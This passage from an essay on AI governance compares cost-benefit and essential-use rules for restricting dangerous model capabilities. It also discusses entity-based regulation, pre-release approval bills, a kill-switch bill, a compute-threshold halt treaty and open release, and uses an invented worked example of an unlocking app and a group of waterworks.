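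Need matters only when the limit is being set, because a more beneficial activity can justify a looser limit. Maritime regulators looked at aviation to work out how much benefit should outweigh the risk of one death, using company revenue as the measure of benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would suit AI, since revenue may not reflect scientific advances. Measured by revenue, a frivolous service also appears as valuable as a life-saving one that earns the same. Once the limit is in force, a developer whose model falls below it can sell to anyone for any purpose, while a hospital that needs a model above it gets no exception.

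A risk threshold could still help a regulator choose which capabilities to restrict, which the essential-use test cannot do. The regulator could list those whose estimated risk is clearly too high and then consider exemptions. Rough estimates might be good enough for that.

### Weighing misuse against legitimate use

Anderljung and Hazell offer the closest thing to an earlier framework for deciding when to restrict AI capabilities. By default, they prefer to act late. Police investigating a fraud know what the fraudster did with an email, while the model's developer saw only a request to write one. Restricting the capability is blunter, and they think the case for it is stronger under three conditions.

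One condition for restricting a capability is that later measures would not be enough. A city cannot protect every place where someone might release a nerve agent, and punishing the attacker afterwards does not help the victims. Another is that the harm is large, either compared with the benefits, as with an app that undresses people in photographs, or in absolute terms, as with software that could design poisons, which may do more good than harm overall and still justify an expensive safeguard. The remaining condition is that the restriction interferes little with legitimate use.

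They combine these considerations in a formula, which in plain terms is

harm prevented ÷ value lost = (total harm from misuse ÷ total value of legitimate use) × (share of harm prevented ÷ share of value lost).

(The last fraction follows the paper's formula; the paper's text has it upside down.) A restriction does more good than harm if the result is above 1, leaving aside the cost of running it. If misuse does a tenth as much harm as legitimate use does good, the share of misuse that the restriction removes has to be more than ten times the share of legitimate use it removes.

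Many filters would fail that test. Anderljung and Hazell describe an image filter that might block any mention of "breast stroke" but allow a request for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid. They therefore prefer invisible watermarks for images, which help platforms detect fakes and barely affect honest users. For drug-discovery software, they suggest blocking molecules above a certain predicted toxicity, with an approval process for researchers who need such molecules to develop countermeasures. That process amounts to an essential-use exemption, although they do not call it one or say what an applicant would have to show.

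Unlike an essential-use rule, this approach counts every legitimate use according to its value, whether it is surgery or a joke. With enough users, the total value of the jokes can exceed that of the surgery.

### An example with opposite verdicts

As an example with invented numbers, suppose two applicants want to use a hosted model that writes working attacks on software. One sells an app that unlocks people's own televisions and games consoles to run programs the manufacturer blocks. The other is a group of 40 small waterworks that want to test old control systems, which no scanning service covers. Giving either applicant access might leak the capability to criminals, who would then do €10 billion of damage.

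| | Unlocking app | Waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit per year | €200 million (20 million customers at €10 each) | €30 million (attacks prevented) |
| Chance of a leak per year | 1 percent | 0.5 percent |
| Expected harm per year | €100 million | €50 million |
| Harm prevented by refusing ÷ value lost | 0.5 | 1.67 |
| Cost-benefit verdict | Allow | Refuse |
| Essential-use verdict | Refuse | Allow |

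The rules give different results for the app because the essential-use rule gives its €200 million of benefit no weight. Running a blocked game on a console is not a matter of health, safety or the functioning of society, so the regulator never compares the benefit with the risk.

They disagree about the waterworks for a different reason. The applicants pass both criteria because clean water is necessary and they have no alternative, but neither criterion requires comparing the benefit with the harm. On these numbers, the exemption does €20 million more harm than good in an average year. This is a defect in the essential-use rule, and I see no way to defend the exemption if the numbers are right.

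An economist could object that money understates the value of safe water. If the regulator counted the waterworks' benefit double, at €60 million, the cost-benefit test would also favour allowing the use. The regulator would then be judging necessity within the calculation, as can happen with PFAS.

The cost-benefit rule's reliance on numbers is also its weakness. It allows the app only if the chance of a leak is below 2 percent a year. Nobody has the data to tell a 1 percent chance from a 3 percent chance, and the company selling the app would surely argue for 1 percent. The essential-use test refuses the app whatever the estimate. A sensible compromise would be to keep the essential-use test but also refuse any exemption whose expected harm clearly exceeds its benefit.

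### Rules for companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers as companies, with less emphasis on individual models or uses. Its sample law covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. The duties could range from publishing information about risks to the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo.

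Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating AI developers rather than individual models, partly because rules about models go out of date quickly. A California bill of 2024 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI's small o1-mini almost certainly used fewer, yet it beat many leading models at programming and mathematics. Some dangers also depend little on any particular model. A company might let a foreign government steal a secret algorithm, or hire a saboteur. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Medicines and CFCs rarely become more dangerous after they leave the factory, which is a reason to be careful about borrowing rules for AI from chemical regulation.

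They are even more critical of rules about uses. A Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025 would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected access to jobs and services. As they read it, a small business might have had to write both before advertising a job on social media. They also warn that a rule about the best way to use a technology builds in present assumptions about how the world should work. That criticism clearly applies to an official deciding which uses society needs, though restricting only a few listed capabilities would limit the damage.

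Ball and Ramakrishnan raise another objection that is harder to answer. If finding a dangerous property in a model triggers regulation, developers have a reason not to look for it. An essential-use regulator would therefore have to test models itself, and it would need some power over the companies to do so. The two approaches could work together, with a rule for large developers requiring them to open their models to testing before anyone decides what to list.

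Under a company rule, a developer that followed its safety procedures could serve both the unlocking app and the waterworks, whether or not they needed the capability. If models well behind the leading ones become able to help make biological weapons, a rule for the biggest spenders will also miss many of their developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who support the approach, say they have no very good answer to that.

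American legislators have proposed basing AI safety requirements on a company's size. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill of June 2026, would have required safety frameworks from large developers. ArcaMax reports that the bill defined these as developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

### Government approval before release

The case for approval before release is simplest when a developer plans to publish a model's weights. Nobody can recall the copies, so any check has to come first. Governments also have intelligence about attackers and weak points in infrastructure that companies lack. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), Senator Adam Schiff adds the political argument that Congress let social media companies regulate themselves and that this failed.

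OpenAI once openly advocated licensing powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but policy later moved towards having companies publish their own safety plans. The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 changed attitudes again. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a remarkable shift since then, most visibly among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing the security risks.

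Three major proposals were before Congress or in draft at the start of December 2026, and none had become law. Transformer (December 2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how far they go beyond that:

- Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
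- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July. It relied on independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. One supporter, Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom, argued in a statement published by Capitol Releases that fixed rules cannot keep up with the technology but a competitive market of independent verifiers could.

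The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is more doubtful about private assessors. It suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading developers. But requiring assessment before release is effective only if the government's testing centre has the staff and tools to keep pace with every release. The same is true of an essential-use regulator, which would also have to assess alternatives and needs.

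Transformer describes the power to block models as based on danger and mentions no test of need. A model that is safe enough can go on sale even if nobody needs it, and a refusal could deny a model to everyone, including the waterworks. This power would still be the easiest of the rivals to combine with an essential-use exemption. The government would refuse general release and then consider applications from people with a strong claim to the model.

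Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would act after release. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to a press release from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

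Whether such an order should exempt essential users depends on the emergency. If criminals are misusing a model, a hospital's security team could reasonably keep it, but if the model itself is out of control, the hospital's copy is as dangerous as any other.

### A halt above a computing threshold

Scher and colleagues want governments to stop the development of superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task), possibly for decades. They argue that nobody can reliably give a model the goals its developers intend or predict before training which abilities it will have, so waiting for a clear warning could mean stopping too late. Many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent. With about 8 billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 800 million lives. Other industries take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely.

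The limit is well below what developers already do. By 2025, about 30 models had used more than ten times the computing at which the draft treaty would ban training, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Even so, a good deal would remain legal:

- running existing models, with monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025
- training below 10²² operations without approval
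- training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations with approved methods and written permission from American and Chinese inspectors
- applied research that does not advance general abilities, such as work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling.

The treaty's technical body could also make exceptions for safety tests, medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities that its director deems safe, including training runs above the ban's threshold. These exceptions resemble essential-use exemptions, but they depend on whether an activity is safe rather than whether it is essential. A driverless taxi could get one, while a hospital that needed a stronger general model to defend its network probably could not.

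A limit on computing would not hold for long by itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ operations to train now would take 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report the training. So they would also ban research into better training methods. They dislike banning research, but they think the treaty would fail without the ban.

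They also wrote the draft for a world in which existing models were not yet very dangerous. If a model that could cause a catastrophe already exists, they say, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new models. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview five months after the draft came out. A halt signed now would prevent stronger successors but leave models of that kind running, so governments would still have to decide who may use them. An essential-use rule could help them decide.

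### Open release

The opposite approach is to publish the weights and let everyone have the capability. Mark Zuckerberg argued in a 2024 essay, when his company, Meta, was publishing its Llama models, that open release would keep power over AI from concentrating in a few companies. He also thought that if everyone had similar models, governments and large institutions could use their far greater computing power to keep bad actors in check. A year later he wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to release.

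Some people who are not campaigning for open weights also support part of the case for wide access. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that hardening infrastructure against AI attacks will probably require deploying leading models broadly. Anderljung and Hazell warn that cutting off academics' access to powerful models would make it harder for society to examine them.

Open release would reach people whom vetted-access programmes leave out. A small waterworks would not have to prove its importance to get a copy of the model, and a foreign government could not switch that copy off. But access alone does not repair software, as Project Glasswing's backlog showed, and publishing the model would have let attackers find the same flaws.

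The argument from defence is weakest for biology, because vaccines reach people far more slowly than patches reach computers. Scher and colleagues add that even where defence eventually wins, models will probably be able to attack infrastructure for a period before anyone has secured it.

The risk of concentrating power is a better argument against an essential-use rule. The rule would let officials decide whose purposes count, and established organisations would find it easier to apply than others would. Scher and colleagues also worry about concentrated power, but they see it as a reason for restriction. They think that if a company builds a superintelligence it can control, between one and ten people might end up in charge of it, so they would rather nobody built one yet. Publishing today's models would not prevent that outcome if a company kept its next one to itself.

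### Where the camps divide

Much of the disagreement is about what should happen when there is not enough evidence. Under open release, a capability stays available unless somebody shows that it is too dangerous. Under an approval system, the developer usually has to satisfy the government first. Scher and colleagues would put the heaviest burden of proof on anyone who wants to resume development. One condition they suggest is that a research field has had years of success at making AI follow human intentions. The essential-use rule requires the regulator to justify listing a capability and then the user to justify an exemption.

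The burden of proof should depend mostly on whether the regulator can undo the decision, so a company that wants to publish a model's weights should have to make a much stronger case than one that wants to host the model.

The camps also disagree about convenience. A cost-benefit analyst would count €10 of enjoyment for each of 20 million people as a €200 million benefit that a regulator shouldn't ignore. People accept a similar trade on the roads, where drivers don't have to prove that a trip is essential, even though some pedestrians are killed by people driving for pleasure. The best reply is that a car crash kills a few people, while a pandemic could kill millions, most of whom never used the model. It makes sense to count convenience when the risks are ordinary, but not when the worst outcome is a catastrophe for people who got none of the benefit. An essential-use rule that also covered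 minor hazards would be much harder to defend.

A rule that ignored probabilities whenever harm might be irreversible would often give no answer, because refusing access can also cause irreversible harm. If a laboratory cannot use a model and its vaccine arrives a month late as a result, the deaths caused by the delay are irreversible too. Even the halt treaty's drafters base their argument on a probability. Koessler and colleagues would still use probability estimates but require a wider safety margin when the harm is large and irreversible.

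They cite a Dutch nuclear rule that shows how steep such a margin can be. The highest acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 10 × N people is

10⁻⁵ ÷ N².

Under a formula the Dutch wrote for nuclear plants, an accident that kills 10 people may have a chance of at most 1 in 100,000, and one that kills 100 may have a chance of at most 1 in 10 million. If a regulator applied the formula to an AI model that might help kill a million people, the limit would be one in a quadrillion. No developer could show that its model met that limit, so in practice the rule would be a ban, and the regulator would again have to decide who should get an exception.
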